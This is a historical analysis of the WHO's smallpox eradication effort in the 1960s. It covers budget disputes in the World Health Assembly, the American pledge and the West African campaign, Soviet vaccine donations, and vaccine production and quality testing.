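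The second attempt, in 1963, came from the American delegation. Bhattacharya and Campani write that the American delegate proposed including $10 million in the regular budget, and that the proposal failed to win a majority despite support from several African delegations. The official history, citing the WHO's minutes, gives a somewhat different account. The $10 million was the Director-General's estimate from the year before of all the outside help that eradication would need. The American delegate, C. L. Williams, observed that the WHO planned to spend only $227,100 on smallpox in 1964. He argued that if $10 million over five years was enough, the regular budget should supply it so that the programme would not have to wait for donations. A number of delegates agreed.

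Williams was therefore arguing for roughly $2 million a year, a total he had not come up with himself. The official history mentions neither a formal American proposal nor a vote. His position is also hard to reconcile with American policy in 1965, when he introduced a resolution asking the Director-General to "seek anew the necessary financial and other resources". He may have gone beyond his government's policy in 1963, or the policy may have changed. Either way, an American argued for compulsory funding two years before the United States committed itself to the campaign, and the WHO's leadership resisted him.

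Candau had reasons to resist. Malaria eradication was already in trouble, and a special smallpox budget would have made the WHO responsible for a second campaign that he expected to fail. He also knew from working in Brazil that the 80 per cent vaccination target was impossible to reach in the Amazon. This account comes from a history that Henderson helped write. The two men who successively led the later campaign remembered Candau differently. According to Bhattacharya and Campani, Henderson described him as working behind the scenes against smallpox eradication, while Arita recalled him defending it before the Executive Board in 1966.

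In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union co-sponsored a resolution with Australia, Chile, India and Liberia. In the adopted text, the Assembly asked the Director-General to make up the shortage of vaccine and equipment from future regular budgets, if necessary by taking money from less important work. His proposed budget for 1966 nevertheless included less than $200,000 for smallpox. American support in the Assembly could not change the programme while the Director-General and the main contributors left the budget as it was.

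### The vaccine appeal of 1963

India's national campaign, which began in 1962, was short of vaccine even though the Soviet Union was giving it about 100 million doses a year directly. In April 1963 the director of the WHO's South-East Asia office warned Kaul that an appeal to member states the previous July had brought practically no response. He wrote that the WHO had "pushed a government into a vast programme" and would bear much of the moral responsibility if it failed. A month later Kaul told the Assembly that he hoped donations would supply all the vaccine needed.

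In June 1963 the Director-General made an emergency appeal for 30 million doses of vaccine. India alone expected to fall 50 to 100 million doses short each year. Fifteen countries pledged about 15 million doses, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was among them. The official history gives the status of each pledge as of February 1965.

| Status in February 1965 | Countries | Doses pledged |
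|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Britain, Switzerland, Madagascar, Japan | 6,625,000 |
| Failed the quality test | Peru, Egypt, France, Cambodia | 4,400,000 |
| Samples not yet received | Bulgaria, Yugoslavia | 2,000,000 |
| Test results awaited | Tunisia, Colombia, Pakistan, Portugal | 1,600,000 (Portugal gave no figure) |
| Passed, but not yet accepted because Chile had not stated the value | Chile | 350,000 |

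Nearly a third of the pledged vaccine failed its quality test. The WHO's procedures also delayed good vaccine. Donors had to send samples from every lot to a WHO reference laboratory. The samples passed through a small biological standards unit that otherwise had nothing to do with the smallpox programme, and the laboratory waited until it had enough samples to make testing worthwhile. Results often took six to 18 months, and arranging shipment could take weeks more. Some producers gave up waiting and sent the vaccine elsewhere, so the process had to start again with a new lot.

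Few countries had laboratories able to make vaccine in quantity, so more generous donors could have supplied only part of what was missing. UNICEF might have paid for more, but it told Candau in July 1962 that it would not support a separate mass campaign against smallpox. It gave almost $250,000 between 1960 and 1966, mainly for vaccine production equipment.

### Stagnation or foundation

Henderson later claimed that the worldwide programme struggled until the United States intervened. Ogden, who wrote CDC's own history, concludes that the programme begun in 1958 had "relatively little impact" because it lacked a deadline and specific support. His judgement is not independent of Henderson's, since he acknowledges taking much of his information on the wider campaign from draft chapters of the WHO history that Henderson had given him.

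Bhattacharya and Campani argue that these years laid the foundation for everything that followed, and note that Arita called them the preparatory phase. India tested eradication in one district of each state in 1960 and 1961, then used the results to justify its national programme. In East Pakistan, teams spent eight months vaccinating two districts with a combined population of 7.6 million, and Pakistan used this trial to justify a national campaign. Bhattacharya and Campani argue that such projects provided the evidence that smallpox could be eradicated and created the administrative links through which WHO staff later worked.

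The numbers at first seem to support Bhattacharya and Campani. By the official history's estimate, the number of endemic countries and territories fell from 59 in 1959 to 31 in 1967, and the share of the world's population living in them fell from 59 to 31 per cent. Iraq, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Iran and Ecuador all ended transmission between 1959 and 1963.

China, however, accounts for most of the decline in the number of people living in endemic countries. It had 657 million people in 1959 and ended transmission in about 1961 without help from the WHO, of which it was not a member. Excluding China, about 1.08 billion people lived in endemic countries in both years, because population growth and the return of smallpox to South Africa offset the successes elsewhere. The official history also lists China, Iraq, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Thailand among the countries that were already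 close to ending transmission when the programme began. Reported cases are not a reliable measure of progress, since WHO staff later estimated that countries had been reporting about one case in a hundred.

The WHO's influence is easier to see in South Asia. The regional director's letter of 1963 is good evidence that the WHO helped push India into a national campaign, although an Indian research council had set up a committee on eradication in May 1958, before the Assembly adopted its resolution. But smallpox was still endemic in India and Pakistan in 1967. Indian assessments had found that the high official coverage figures included unsuccessful vaccinations, people vaccinated several times and falsified reports. Burma was more successful, ending transmission in about 1965 through mass vaccination and good rural health services, but the accounts list no WHO spending on smallpox projects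 there until 1966.

Bhattacharya and Campani sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. They call the Assembly's resolutions a legally binding agreement, although the 1959 text only recommended that countries organise programmes. They also write that money released in 1963 allowed regional offices to copy the smallpox unit at headquarters, but by their own account that unit did not exist until 1965. They say the expert committee that met in January 1964 provided "a blueprint for the intensification of action". Yet the committee made no reference to surveillance and containment, according to the official history, and its decision to raise the vaccination target from 80 to 100 per cent of the population increased Candau's doubts.

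The WHO's own programme had too little money and staff to achieve much, as Henderson and Ogden argue. As Bhattacharya and Campani argue, governments made progress anyway and get too little credit in histories centred on the Americans. WHO headquarters did not know how much progress they had made. In 1965 Candau reported that 12 countries had eradicated smallpox since 1959, but according to dates later compiled for the official history, 23 had done so by the end of 1964.

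## The American commitment, 1964–1966

In March 1964 the United States co-sponsored a resolution on smallpox but offered no money. Twenty months later it promised to help eradicate the disease from 18 African countries. The change grew out of a presidential speech that did not mention smallpox, a struggling measles project and a dispute between two American agencies, rather than a single decision.

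### From Johnson's speech to the pledge of May 1965

The United Nations had named 1965, its twentieth anniversary year, International Cooperation Year. In his *Commencement Address at Holy Cross College* (1964), given on 10 June, President Lyndon Johnson proposed to devote the year to "finding new techniques for making man's knowledge serve man's welfare". He described poverty, disease and the need for new natural resources as problems that would outlast the Cold War, and he hoped for advances that would "bypass the politics of the cold war".

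The diseases Johnson cited were tuberculosis, dysentery, measles and leprosy. His practical example was measles immunisation. After pilot projects in West Africa, the United States was helping to vaccinate a quarter of the susceptible people in seven countries there. He promised to expand such work to every continent. Health officials who favoured smallpox eradication could now present it as a way to keep that promise.

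Benjamin Blood and James Watt of the United States Public Health Service first tried to commit the country to eradication by proposing a presidential message for World Health Day, 7 April 1965, when the WHO's theme was vigilance against smallpox. They argued that eradication would remove the need for constant vigilance. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, "no action was taken", but Manela writes that the White House agreed and released the statement with minor revisions. He calls it the first tangible sign of American support.

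The letters Manela cites are better evidence that the White House approved a draft than that it issued one, because one is undated and the other is from 12 March, almost four weeks before World Health Day. The official history gives no source for its denial. The disagreement matters little to the outcome, because Manela himself describes the April text as vague.

The next opportunity was the World Health Assembly in May. Harlan Cleveland, the Assistant Secretary of State who led American planning for International Cooperation Year, worked on a statement with the White House and the delegation in Geneva. On 18 May the White House announced that Johnson had told the delegation to pledge support for a programme to eradicate smallpox "completely from the earth within the next decade". In his statement, Johnson called the technical problems "minimal" and said the administrative ones could be solved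 through international cooperation. He said the United States was ready to work with others to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975".

Accounts differ on who persuaded the White House. Ogden credits Public Health Service staff led by Donald Henderson, then head of the Surveillance Section at CDC. The official history, which Henderson helped write, credits Blood and Watt. Its version is probably better, since Henderson had no reason to understate his own part.

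The pledge set a date but did not specify an amount of money. It offered staff and other resources to the Pan American Health Organization, the WHO's office for the Americas. It also offered help with vaccine laboratories in developing countries. According to *Western and Central Africa*, the official history's chapter on that region, American officials had in mind a laboratory in Kenya and support for campaigns in South America. They were not yet planning a smallpox campaign in West Africa.

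### How a measles project became a smallpox campaign

The African programme began with Paul Lambin, the health minister of newly independent Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso). In 1960 he visited the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, where he learned of a new measles vaccine and asked for a trial. In much of West Africa, measles killed at least a tenth of the children who caught it. In 1961 Harry Meyer and his colleagues tested the vaccine on 600 children in Upper Volta and found it safe and effective. Over the winter of 1962–1963, mobile health teams vaccinated 731,548 children there, and reported measles fell sharply for two years.

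Neighbouring countries asked for the same help. The United States Agency for International Development (AID), which ran American bilateral aid, allotted $1,478,000 in 1964 for vehicles, vaccine and jet injectors, devices that force vaccine through the skin under high pressure. In December it asked CDC to send Lawrence Altman for six weeks to check on the campaigns, and he stayed six months. The trucks were too large and spare parts were not available locally, the injectors often failed, and the vaccine needed refrigeration that the teams did not have.

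AID nevertheless wanted to expand the work. In June 1965 the vaccine's manufacturer brought Lambin to the United States on a tour. He impressed AID's director, who asked for a plan covering 16 countries. AID then asked CDC to lend it nine epidemiologists for four to six months each. CDC would have had to cut back its own programmes to supply them, so it assigned Henderson to review the request.

Henderson and his colleagues thought the measles plan was poor policy. AID intended to vaccinate the young children in a quarter of each country every year for four years, after which governments would pay to protect children born later. The vaccine cost more than a dollar a dose, and few of these governments could afford yellow fever vaccine at a tenth of that price. Within three or four years of vaccination in any area, enough unprotected children would have been born for measles to return to its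 old level, and parents would expect a vaccine they could no longer get.

CDC could not simply refuse, because the United States had already promised measles campaigns to 11 countries. It proposed adding smallpox eradication, which could bring a lasting benefit even if the measles work lapsed. It also had a suitable tool in the jet injector, which Aaron Ismach, a civilian employee of the United States Army, had adapted to place smallpox vaccine within the skin. Ismach had then built a model that ran on a foot pedal. In a trial in Brazil in early 1965, a campaign using the injector cost a third as much as one using ordinary methods.

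AID readily accepted the combination for its 16 countries, which had about 50 million people, but it would not include Nigeria and Ghana, which together had more than 60 million. An AID memorandum of 19 July called the African problem "too great for any one donor" and said that, with a few exceptions, the United States wanted only "a modest demonstration of US interest and presence" in the region, without major spending.

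CDC believed that leaving out Nigeria would defeat the programme's purpose. Nigeria had reported almost three-quarters of the region's smallpox cases in 1965 and lay at its centre, so travellers would keep carrying the virus into neighbouring countries. On 20 August CDC submitted a five-year plan for 18 countries. Senior WHO officials visited Washington and urged AID to adopt it, but said that WHO could not afford to cover Nigeria and Ghana.

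The Public Health Service, CDC's parent agency, had the stronger bargaining position because AID had made promises it could not keep without medical staff and could not quickly find them elsewhere. The Service would supply staff only for a programme that included smallpox and all 18 countries. On 10 November Henderson and his colleague Henry Gelfand warned in a memorandum that the Service would withdraw its implied commitments if there was no decision by 15 November. AID gave way, and on 23 November the White House announced plans to protect 105 million people in 18 countries. Henderson and Gelfand were already on their way to Upper Volta to present the programme to African health ministers.

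The list later grew to 20. The United States had no diplomatic relations with Congo (Brazzaville), but the health organisation of the former French colonies in central Africa insisted that either all its members take part or none. Equatorial Guinea joined after its independence in 1968.

CDC estimated that AID would have to spend about $7 million a year, some 40 per cent of it on measles. Measles vaccination was the main attraction for African governments that had little smallpox. Nigeria was an exception, as G. Adeyemi Ademola, a senior health official there, had already drawn up a national smallpox eradication plan and was about to send it to the WHO and AID.

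American officials stationed in the region were less enthusiastic than their hosts. Many believed that health would improve as economies grew and that separate health campaigns diverted money from development. They also pointed out that AID did not pay for petrol or vehicle repairs, which could leave fully equipped teams unable to move. Candau agreed to cover these costs from WHO funds where necessary, though he was uneasy that the WHO would be buying fuel for American vehicles in a bilateral programme. The WHO eventually spent $1.1 million on these costs in 13 countries.

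Field operations began in January 1967. The region's countries reported 11,129 cases of smallpox that year and 66 in 1970, all in Nigeria, which had fought a civil war for most of that time. The last case occurred in May 1970, well within the planned five years. Foege, Millar and Henderson (1998), who had all worked on the programme, attribute the speed to surveillance and containment in *Smallpox eradication in West and Central Africa*. Their explanation fits the early finish, though the teams also vaccinated on a very large scale.

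### Why Washington agreed

Historians explain the American decision in different ways, partly because they are explaining different steps. Manela focuses on the pledge of May 1965 and the political needs of the White House. The official history focuses on the African programme of November and calls it "a reluctantly accepted by-product" of the measles campaign. The records of the bargaining between AID and CDC support that description. But the programme needed White House approval, and Johnson's staff backed CDC's plan when they learned of it, as the May pledge had given them a reason to do.

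Manela argues that the Vietnam War was damaging the American reputation in developing countries and that the administration wanted to show its commitment to international cooperation. This is plausible for 1965, but he quotes no document linking smallpox to the war. In June 1964, before he sent combat troops to Vietnam, Johnson had already promised to expand disease control. The war may have made the White House more receptive to a health initiative it already had other reasons to want.

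People drew different lessons from the failure of malaria eradication. In 1962 one specialist told Watt that it would be salutary "to prove just once that one communicable disease can be eradicated", and named smallpox as his choice. American experts like him saw malaria's troubles as a reason to pick an easier target, but Candau and UNICEF concluded that they should avoid another eradication campaign. The failure therefore helped the case for smallpox eradication only among people who already thought the two diseases were very different.

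Cost is a more straightforward motive. Manela describes smallpox eradication as a "relatively inexpensive, uncontroversial" way for Johnson to show support for cooperation, and the May pledge did not commit him to spending any particular amount. The potential saving was large. Routine smallpox vaccination in the United States was estimated at the time to cost $20 million a year, but later studies put the figure at almost $150 million.

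Fear of importation was also based on experience. A boy with smallpox had travelled from Brazil through New York to Toronto, and CDC had put more than 1,000 people under observation. The agency calculated that Brazil was by far the most likely source of another imported case. In November 1964 its acting director, David Sencer, sent the Surgeon General an outline for ending smallpox in the Americas by 1970.

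This concern fits the May pledge, which promised help to the Pan American Health Organization, better than it fits a programme in West Africa. A smallpox scare in Washington came too late to influence the pledge, because the patient, a Ghanaian visitor, entered hospital on 20 May 1965, two days after it. Doctors treated her case as smallpox for several weeks before changing the diagnosis to chickenpox.

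*The End of a Global Pox* (Reinhardt 2015) presents the campaign as an extension of American technological, medical and political power. Reinhardt also credits the internationalism of Johnson's domestic reformers, and writes in *The Fascinating Puzzlement over Smallpox Eradication* that this outlook made eradication possible. The AID memorandum supports his point about American power, since it openly treats health aid as a way to establish an American presence. It also shows that this ambition was limited, because AID wanted to spend little on that presence and CDC had to force the larger programme on it.

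American officials described health aid differently to different audiences. In Geneva, the delegation presented the smallpox pledge as a contribution to a common task, and it reported home that the Assembly had shown "keen interest". The embassy in Togo saw a "tremendous opportunity for dramatizing" the pledge by adding smallpox vaccine to American health projects. In a speech meant to win support at home, an administration official set aside what he called "soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood" and argued that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty" and that medical help could "penetrate any Iron or Bamboo curtain".

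Manela found the address, which is undated, in the files of Joseph Califano, one of Johnson's aides. The passages he quotes concern American health aid as a whole and do not mention smallpox. Officials also did not keep the two messages strictly apart, since Johnson urged graduating students in Massachusetts to look beyond the Cold War. Still, the address shows how officials could defend the programme to anti-communists. They could argue that working with the Soviet Union on smallpox was not a concession, because healthier countries would be harder for communists to win over.

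### The fight over the WHO budget

While CDC was planning the African campaign, the United States was resisting attempts to fund smallpox eradication through the WHO's regular budget. At the Assembly of May 1965, Kaul estimated that eradication would cost $80 million, including $28 million from abroad. The delegates declared eradication "one of the major objectives of the Organization" but provided no money. The American delegation still opposed using the regular budget for supplies.

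This apparently contradictory position reflected a view of who should control and pay for aid. The United States paid about a third of any increase in the WHO's budget, and most industrialised countries opposed large increases in United Nations agencies' budgets as a matter of policy. Bilateral aid let the United States choose the countries, the staff and the amount. The cost of the smallpox item alone cannot explain American resistance, because under Candau's 1966 request the American share would be $801,660, about a ninth of what AID expected to spend each year in Africa.

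Voluntary donations had failed to finance smallpox eradication, and the malaria programme needed more of the regular budget because its donors were giving less. Candau therefore split his proposal for 1967 into an ordinary budget and a separate allocation of $2,415,000 for smallpox. The Assembly, which had repeatedly endorsed eradication, would now have to decide whether to fund it. According to the official history, a refusal would suggest that the delegates were less committed than their resolutions implied.

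To support the request, the WHO brought Henderson to Geneva in September 1965 to work on a plan with Isao Arita, its only smallpox medical officer, and two senior colleagues. They proposed campaigns in 41 countries over ten years, which they roughly estimated would cost $180 million, including $48.5 million from international sources. The plan's main innovation was to require surveillance from the beginning, whereas malaria planners had added it only after the main spraying campaign. Staff would investigate each smallpox case and treat it as a possible sign of a flaw in the vaccination programme.

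The Executive Board debated the request in January 1966. It agreed in principle to a special allocation, but most members thought $1 million was enough for the first year.

At the Assembly in May, opponents mostly objected to the growth of the whole budget. Eugène Aujaleu of France argued that the WHO's spending should not rise faster than its main contributors' national product grew on average, and he preferred an increase of 5 or 6 per cent. He and others also suggested that the smallpox programme would establish itself better if it started small and expanded later. Some governments had trouble finding the convertible currency to pay their contributions, and poorer countries already free of smallpox had little direct reason to pay more.

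France proposed a budget ceiling of $50 million, including about $1 million for smallpox. The Soviet Union supported this proposal, although it had spent years complaining that the WHO neglected the disease. The United States offered a compromise with $1.4 million for smallpox. Nineteen developing countries spoke in favor of Candau's full request, as did Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. To pass, the budget needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

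| Proposal | Total budget | For smallpox | Votes for | Votes against | Abstentions | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | $50,000,000 | about $1,000,000 | 18 | 66 | 17 | 56 |
| United States | $50,415,000 | about $1,400,000 | 36 | 54 | 7 | 60 |
| Candau | $51,515,000 | $2,415,000 | 60 | 26 | 12 | 58 |

Candau's budget passed with two votes to spare, the narrowest margin for any budget in the WHO's history. Ogden dates the decision to 13 May 1966. Both superpowers had argued for a smaller budget, but the official history gives only vote totals, so it does not show how either voted on the final figure.

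Sources give the increase in the budget as either about 16 per cent or almost 22 per cent, depending on which total for 1966 they start from. Candau's budget of $51,515,000 was 21.4 per cent more than the $42,442,000 first approved for that year. Candau gave the rise as 15.8 per cent because he included supplementary spending added to the 1966 budget. His figure implies a revised 1966 total of about $44.5 million. The lower percentage better measures how much the WHO's budget would grow from one year to the next.

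By either measure, smallpox accounted for only five to six percentage points of the increase. But all three proposals left about $49 million for the WHO's other work, so although much of the discussion was about the size of the budget, the delegates were mainly choosing how much to spend on smallpox.

WHO's voting rules favoured the countries that would benefit from the smallpox programme, because each member had one vote regardless of its contribution. In 1967 the United States contributed $16.6 million to the WHO budget and the Soviet Union $7.1 million, while 52 members paid the minimum of $21,320. Delegates from western and central Africa, whose countries the United States had just promised to help, supported the programme especially strongly. American bilateral aid therefore probably helped to pass a larger WHO budget than the United States wanted.

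The sum was modest, averaging less than $60,000 for each of the 41 countries in the plan, but it was about ten times the previous year's allocation and came from compulsory contributions rather than gifts. The Intensified Programme, the funded and staffed phase of the campaign, could begin in January 1967.

### Candau's doubts and Henderson's appointment

Soon after the vote, Candau privately told the WHO's regional directors that he still doubted eradication was feasible, and warned them against imposing another special programme like the one for malaria on their countries. He thought success would depend on each country developing basic health services. The regional director for South-East Asia agreed, writing in July that eradication there was unlikely in the near future.

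Senior staff acted on these doubts. In July 1966 they cut the headquarters smallpox budget, reducing travel money from $6,400 to $2,400 and consultants' time from 23 months to three. In August two Assistant Directors-General instructed the regional offices to give basic health services the highest priority, and to be ready to use smallpox resources for them. Those services needed almost everything, so they could have used up the new money with little effect on smallpox.

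Candau's public statements were more supportive. On 31 August he told CDC staff training for Africa, by telephone, that the programme would last ten years. WHO staff later received instructions to leave the ten-year target out of official documents because the outcome was so uncertain. Candau had doubts about eradication but did not always obstruct it. He had asked for the money when he could have let the matter drop, and he had agreed to buy the petrol.

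Candau also chose the programme's leader. In November 1965, according to Ogden, he visited the United States and asked the Surgeon General for Henderson by name. Henderson had "mixed feelings". He did not want to leave the African programme he had just fought for, and he doubted that the WHO was serious. In October he and Arita had written to Karel Raška, the Czechoslovak epidemiologist who headed the WHO's communicable disease division and was its strongest advocate of eradication. They warned that the planned central staff was "far less than adequate" and that more than half the supplies and equipment needed from abroad depended on voluntary help.

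Ogden writes that Henderson could not refuse a direct assignment because he was a commissioned officer of the Public Health Service, but says in the same passage that Henderson "ultimately" agreed. In the official history, Henderson appears to have had more choice. After the cuts of July 1966, he told Candau that he doubted he could run a worldwide programme without the promised resources and offered to withdraw his candidature. WHO officials considered letting him go. Raška objected to the cuts, and the WHO eventually restored the money and approved a seven-person headquarters unit.

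Henderson contributed to both accounts, and they could both be largely right. The Surgeon General could order him to Geneva, but the WHO still had to accept him, and he could state his terms before it did. He seems to have been reluctant because he doubted the WHO's support and was attached to the African programme, not because he lacked interest in worldwide eradication.

Henderson became chief of the Smallpox Eradication Unit in November 1966, over Soviet objections to an American in the post. By the end of the year his colleagues in Geneva included a Soviet physician, an American administrative officer and Arita.

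## Soviet vaccine: quantities, quality and diplomatic use

The $2.4 million the Assembly voted for smallpox eradication in 1967 could not have paid for the vaccine. Planners expected to vaccinate about 300 million people a year. According to *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, a chapter of the official history, the vaccine would have cost $3 million to $6 million a year. The WHO therefore decided not to buy vaccine, and kept its budget for consultants, training, research, transport and other equipment. Endemic countries would have to make their own vaccine or rely on donations, and the Soviet Union donated far more than any other country.

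### How much each power gave

Most Soviet vaccine went directly to other governments as bilateral aid, and the rest went through the WHO's special account. The figures below come from the vaccine chapter and from *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, the official history's chapter on the later campaign.

| Route | Years | Soviet Union (doses) | United States (doses) | All donors (doses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
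| Direct to other governments | 1958–79 | over 1,400 million | over 190 million | about 1,590 million |
| Through the WHO | 1958–66 | 25 million | 0 | 47 million |
| Through the WHO | 1967–84 | 298.1 million | 2.4 million | 465.2 million |
| Total | | about 1,720 million | about 190 million | about 2,100 million |

The total for direct gifts includes only the two superpowers, because other countries gave nearly all their vaccine through the WHO. On these figures, the Soviet Union gave nine times as much vaccine as the United States and about 82 per cent of everything donated. The Soviet Union also gave 64 per cent of the vaccine that passed through the WHO from 1967. Manela's Soviet total of nearly 1.7 billion doses omits the first 25 million.

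The figure of 1.4 billion doses is open to interpretation because the official history's sentence could refer either to direct Soviet gifts or to all Soviet gifts. Manela takes it to mean direct gifts, and the table uses his interpretation. If it means all gifts, the Soviet total was about 1.4 billion doses, which would still be 79 per cent of the donated vaccine.

These totals leave out the vaccine that endemic countries made for themselves. Manela compares the Soviet gifts with "roughly two billion" doses used in the whole campaign, but two billion is about the amount that countries donated. About 100 million of those doses were left over at the end and went into a WHO reserve.

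By the official history's figures, India, Bangladesh and Indonesia together made about one billion doses between 1966 and 1977, including some 820 million in India. Counting this local output lowers the Soviet share to a little over half, and counting Brazil, Burma, Kenya and other producers would lower it further. By 1971 laboratories in the endemic regions were making about 250 million doses a year.

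One dose could also provide more than one vaccination from 1968, when vaccinators began to use the bifurcated needle, a short steel needle with two prongs that hold a droplet of vaccine between them. It needed a quarter as much vaccine as older methods, but the WHO kept counting doses in the old way. The official history suggests that, after allowing for waste, each dose the WHO supplied provided about two vaccinations. About half of the direct Soviet gifts arrived before 1967, too early to benefit from the new needle.

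A much smaller figure for the Soviet contribution, 450 million doses, also circulates. *The US cooperated with the Soviets on smallpox*, an opinion piece by Haynes and Li from the COVID-19 pandemic, attributes it to the global health scholar Peter Hotez. The figure is too high for the Soviet gifts through the WHO and far too low for the direct ones. It is close to the 465 million doses that all 27 donor countries gave through the special account from 1967. Someone may have mistaken that total for the Soviet share and left out the direct gifts, but this is a guess based only on how close the two numbers are.

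Comparing the two powers' contributions in dollars understates the Soviet one. The official history values Soviet support from 1967 to 1979, mainly vaccine, at $8.8 million. Donors set the value of their own gifts, and most declared $10 to $16 per thousand doses, although making the vaccine in an industrialised country cost an estimated $30 to $40 per thousand in the early 1970s.

If the Soviet Union gave about 950 million doses in those years, as Manela's reading implies, they would have cost $28 million to $38 million to make at those prices, more than the $25 million recorded for all American support, in cash and in kind. The comparison is rough, because Soviet production may have been cheaper and the American accounts may also undervalue gifts of vaccine. Still, it gives little support to the idea that the United States paid for the campaign while the Soviet Union contributed little of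 value.

### Recipients and the choice of direct gifts

Between 1961 and 1966 the Soviet Union gave about 700 million doses directly to other governments, meeting the yearly needs of India, Afghanistan, Burma and some other countries. India was receiving about 100 million doses a year, probably most of the total. Its own laboratories made only 21 million doses in 1966, so at that rate Soviet gifts made up more than four-fifths of its vaccine. Pakistan had received Soviet vaccine during its 1958 epidemic, and some African countries received it later.

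American vaccine went mainly to the campaign in western and central Africa, so the superpowers were mostly supplying different parts of the world. Each government arranged its own deliveries of most of the vaccine, and the WHO drew up plans that took both into account. Haynes and Li's description of CDC and the Soviet Institute of Virus Preparations as having "cooperated to distribute a smallpox vaccine" suggests a joint operation, which did not exist for most of the vaccine.

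The official history does not explain why the Soviet Union sent most of its vaccine directly rather than through the WHO, but it describes advantages of doing so. The WHO's testing and shipping were too slow for a country in the middle of a national campaign, and India needed far more vaccine than the WHO was handling. Before 1967, all gifts through the WHO averaged about 7 million doses a year, less than 2 per cent of what endemic countries needed.

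Direct gifts also gave the donor more control. Moscow could choose the recipient and take the credit, and the vaccine did not have to pass a WHO test. WHO officials at the time considered bilateral aid a matter for the two governments involved and believed they had no authority to inspect it. The United States had the same advantages when it gave vaccine directly, as it did with almost 99 per cent of its donations, compared with just over 80 per cent for the Soviet Union.

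The Soviet Union sent only about 3 per cent of its vaccine through the WHO between 1958 and 1966, but about a quarter between 1967 and 1979. Over the same period the WHO cut the time it needed to process a gift to between six and eight weeks, which suggests that delay had been one of the obstacles to using it. However, India was also making more of its own vaccine by then and needed less from the Soviet Union, which would have raised the WHO's share anyway.

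### What Moscow and the recipients gained

The choice of recipients is consistent with more than one Soviet motive. The Soviet Union had not offered Afghanistan help by January 1959, but Afghanistan was among the main recipients soon afterwards. Supplying it with vaccine protected the Soviet border.

India and Burma stayed outside the Cold War alliances, so the Soviet Union had reason to seek their goodwill. Neither country bordered the Soviet Union, but the Moscow outbreak had shown that reducing smallpox in India also protected the Soviet Union. It is unclear from the pattern of gifts which aim mattered more.

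Free Soviet vaccine allowed India to run a national campaign that its own laboratories could not have supplied, and it gave several governments time to develop their own production. Burma could meet its own needs by 1969 and Indonesia by 1970. India relied increasingly on its own vaccine in the early 1970s, as its four laboratories improved with equipment and advice from the WHO and UNICEF. Their output reached 141 million doses in 1975. India then became a donor, giving 15 million doses through the WHO and sending additional doses directly to Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka.

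There is no good evidence that the gifts brought Moscow political influence. Manela argues that the smallpox programme could not easily be used to pressure poorer governments, as President Johnson had tried to do in India with American food aid. The vaccine's low value supports his argument. The 100 million doses that India received in a year were worth $1.7 million at the average declared value of $17 per thousand doses, and no more than $4 million even at Western production costs. India could therefore probably have replaced them if Moscow had attached conditions.

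Withholding vaccine would also have harmed the Soviet Union. An epidemic in Afghanistan would have sent more cases across the Soviet border, and halting the supply to India would have damaged a campaign that Moscow itself had proposed. A threat to withhold vaccine would therefore have been hard to believe, and it would have lost any force it had as countries began to make their own.

The gifts may still have won goodwill, which is harder to trace than a political concession. Vaccine sent through the WHO probably won less, because the organisation stored donations together in Geneva and sent them out as its own supplies. The largest recipients of WHO vaccine between 1967 and 1979 were Pakistan (69.5 million doses), Zaire (40.8 million) and Bangladesh (36.4 million). Most of the vaccine the WHO received was Soviet, so much of it probably went to governments that were not close to Moscow. Manela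 describes the WHO as a neutral body that could take the credit, which neither superpower would have conceded to the other.

### How laboratories made and tested the vaccine

Smallpox vaccine contained live vaccinia, a virus related to variola that protects against it. In 1967 the WHO sent questionnaires to every producer of freeze-dried vaccine it could identify, and 59 laboratories in 44 countries replied. Most of them grew the virus on the skin of calves or sheep. Workers cleaned the skin, scratched it and applied seed virus. They later harvested the infected pulp, extracted the virus in liquid and added phenol to kill bacteria.

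The workers then measured the liquid into small glass containers and freeze-dried it. They had to dry it thoroughly, because vaccine with more than about 1 per cent moisture lost strength too quickly in storage. In the field, vaccinators mixed the powder with sterile fluid.

Each laboratory also had to stop its virus from changing as it passed from animal to animal. The WHO advised producers to keep a large stock of the original seed virus and to make vaccine only from seed within five passages of it. Many laboratories did not know the history of their seed. One African laboratory's supposed vaccinia strain turned out to be a mixture of vaccinia and cowpox.

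The WHO standard required each millilitre of vaccine to contain at least 100 million pock-forming units, a measure of live virus. To measure this, a technician placed diluted vaccine on a membrane inside a fertilised hen's egg, then counted the spots, or pocks, that the virus produced. The vaccine had to still meet this minimum after four weeks at 37 °C. Vaccine from animal skin could not be sterile, so the standard allowed up to 500 bacteria per millilitre, provided none caused disease.

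Small differences in method could change the result. Using an egg one day younger than the recommended 12 days could make a vaccine seem a quarter as strong as it was. Instead of counting pocks, some laboratories vaccinated ten children and recorded how many developed the expected reaction, which was a poor measure of how much virus the vaccine contained.

In the 1967 survey, which relied on producers' own tests, only 31 of the 59 laboratories reported that their last three batches all had enough live virus, and only 16 reported that all three also passed the heat test. Independent tests gave worse results. Six laboratories submitted 35 batches intended for the eradication campaign, and 22 failed. According to the official history, no more than 10 per cent of the vaccine then in use in endemic countries met the WHO standard.

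This finding casts some doubt on the early Soviet gifts. The WHO had tested the vaccine it received itself, but not the approximately 700 million Soviet doses that went directly to India and its neighbours, so it had no independent evidence of their quality. The estimate of 10 per cent covers vaccine from every source and does not show that Soviet vaccine was bad.

The WHO had no laboratories of its own, so it arranged for the National Institute of Public Health at Bilthoven, in the Netherlands, to test vaccine from around the world. The Connaught laboratories in Toronto did the same for the Americas. After 1968 the WHO asked every donor and every laboratory supplying a national campaign to submit samples regularly.

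The new system also covered bilateral aid. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, WHO smallpox staff after 1967 interpreted the Executive Board's 1958 quality requirement as applying to all vaccine used in the campaigns they supported, whoever supplied it.

The heat test took four weeks and was the slowest part of the process. In 1969 Arita and the Bilthoven laboratory compared it with a one-hour test at 100 °C. Across 139 batches, vaccine that started strong enough and kept enough live virus after the one-hour test always passed the four-week test. Bilthoven could then approve good vaccine almost a month sooner, and it used the longer test only on batches that failed the short one.

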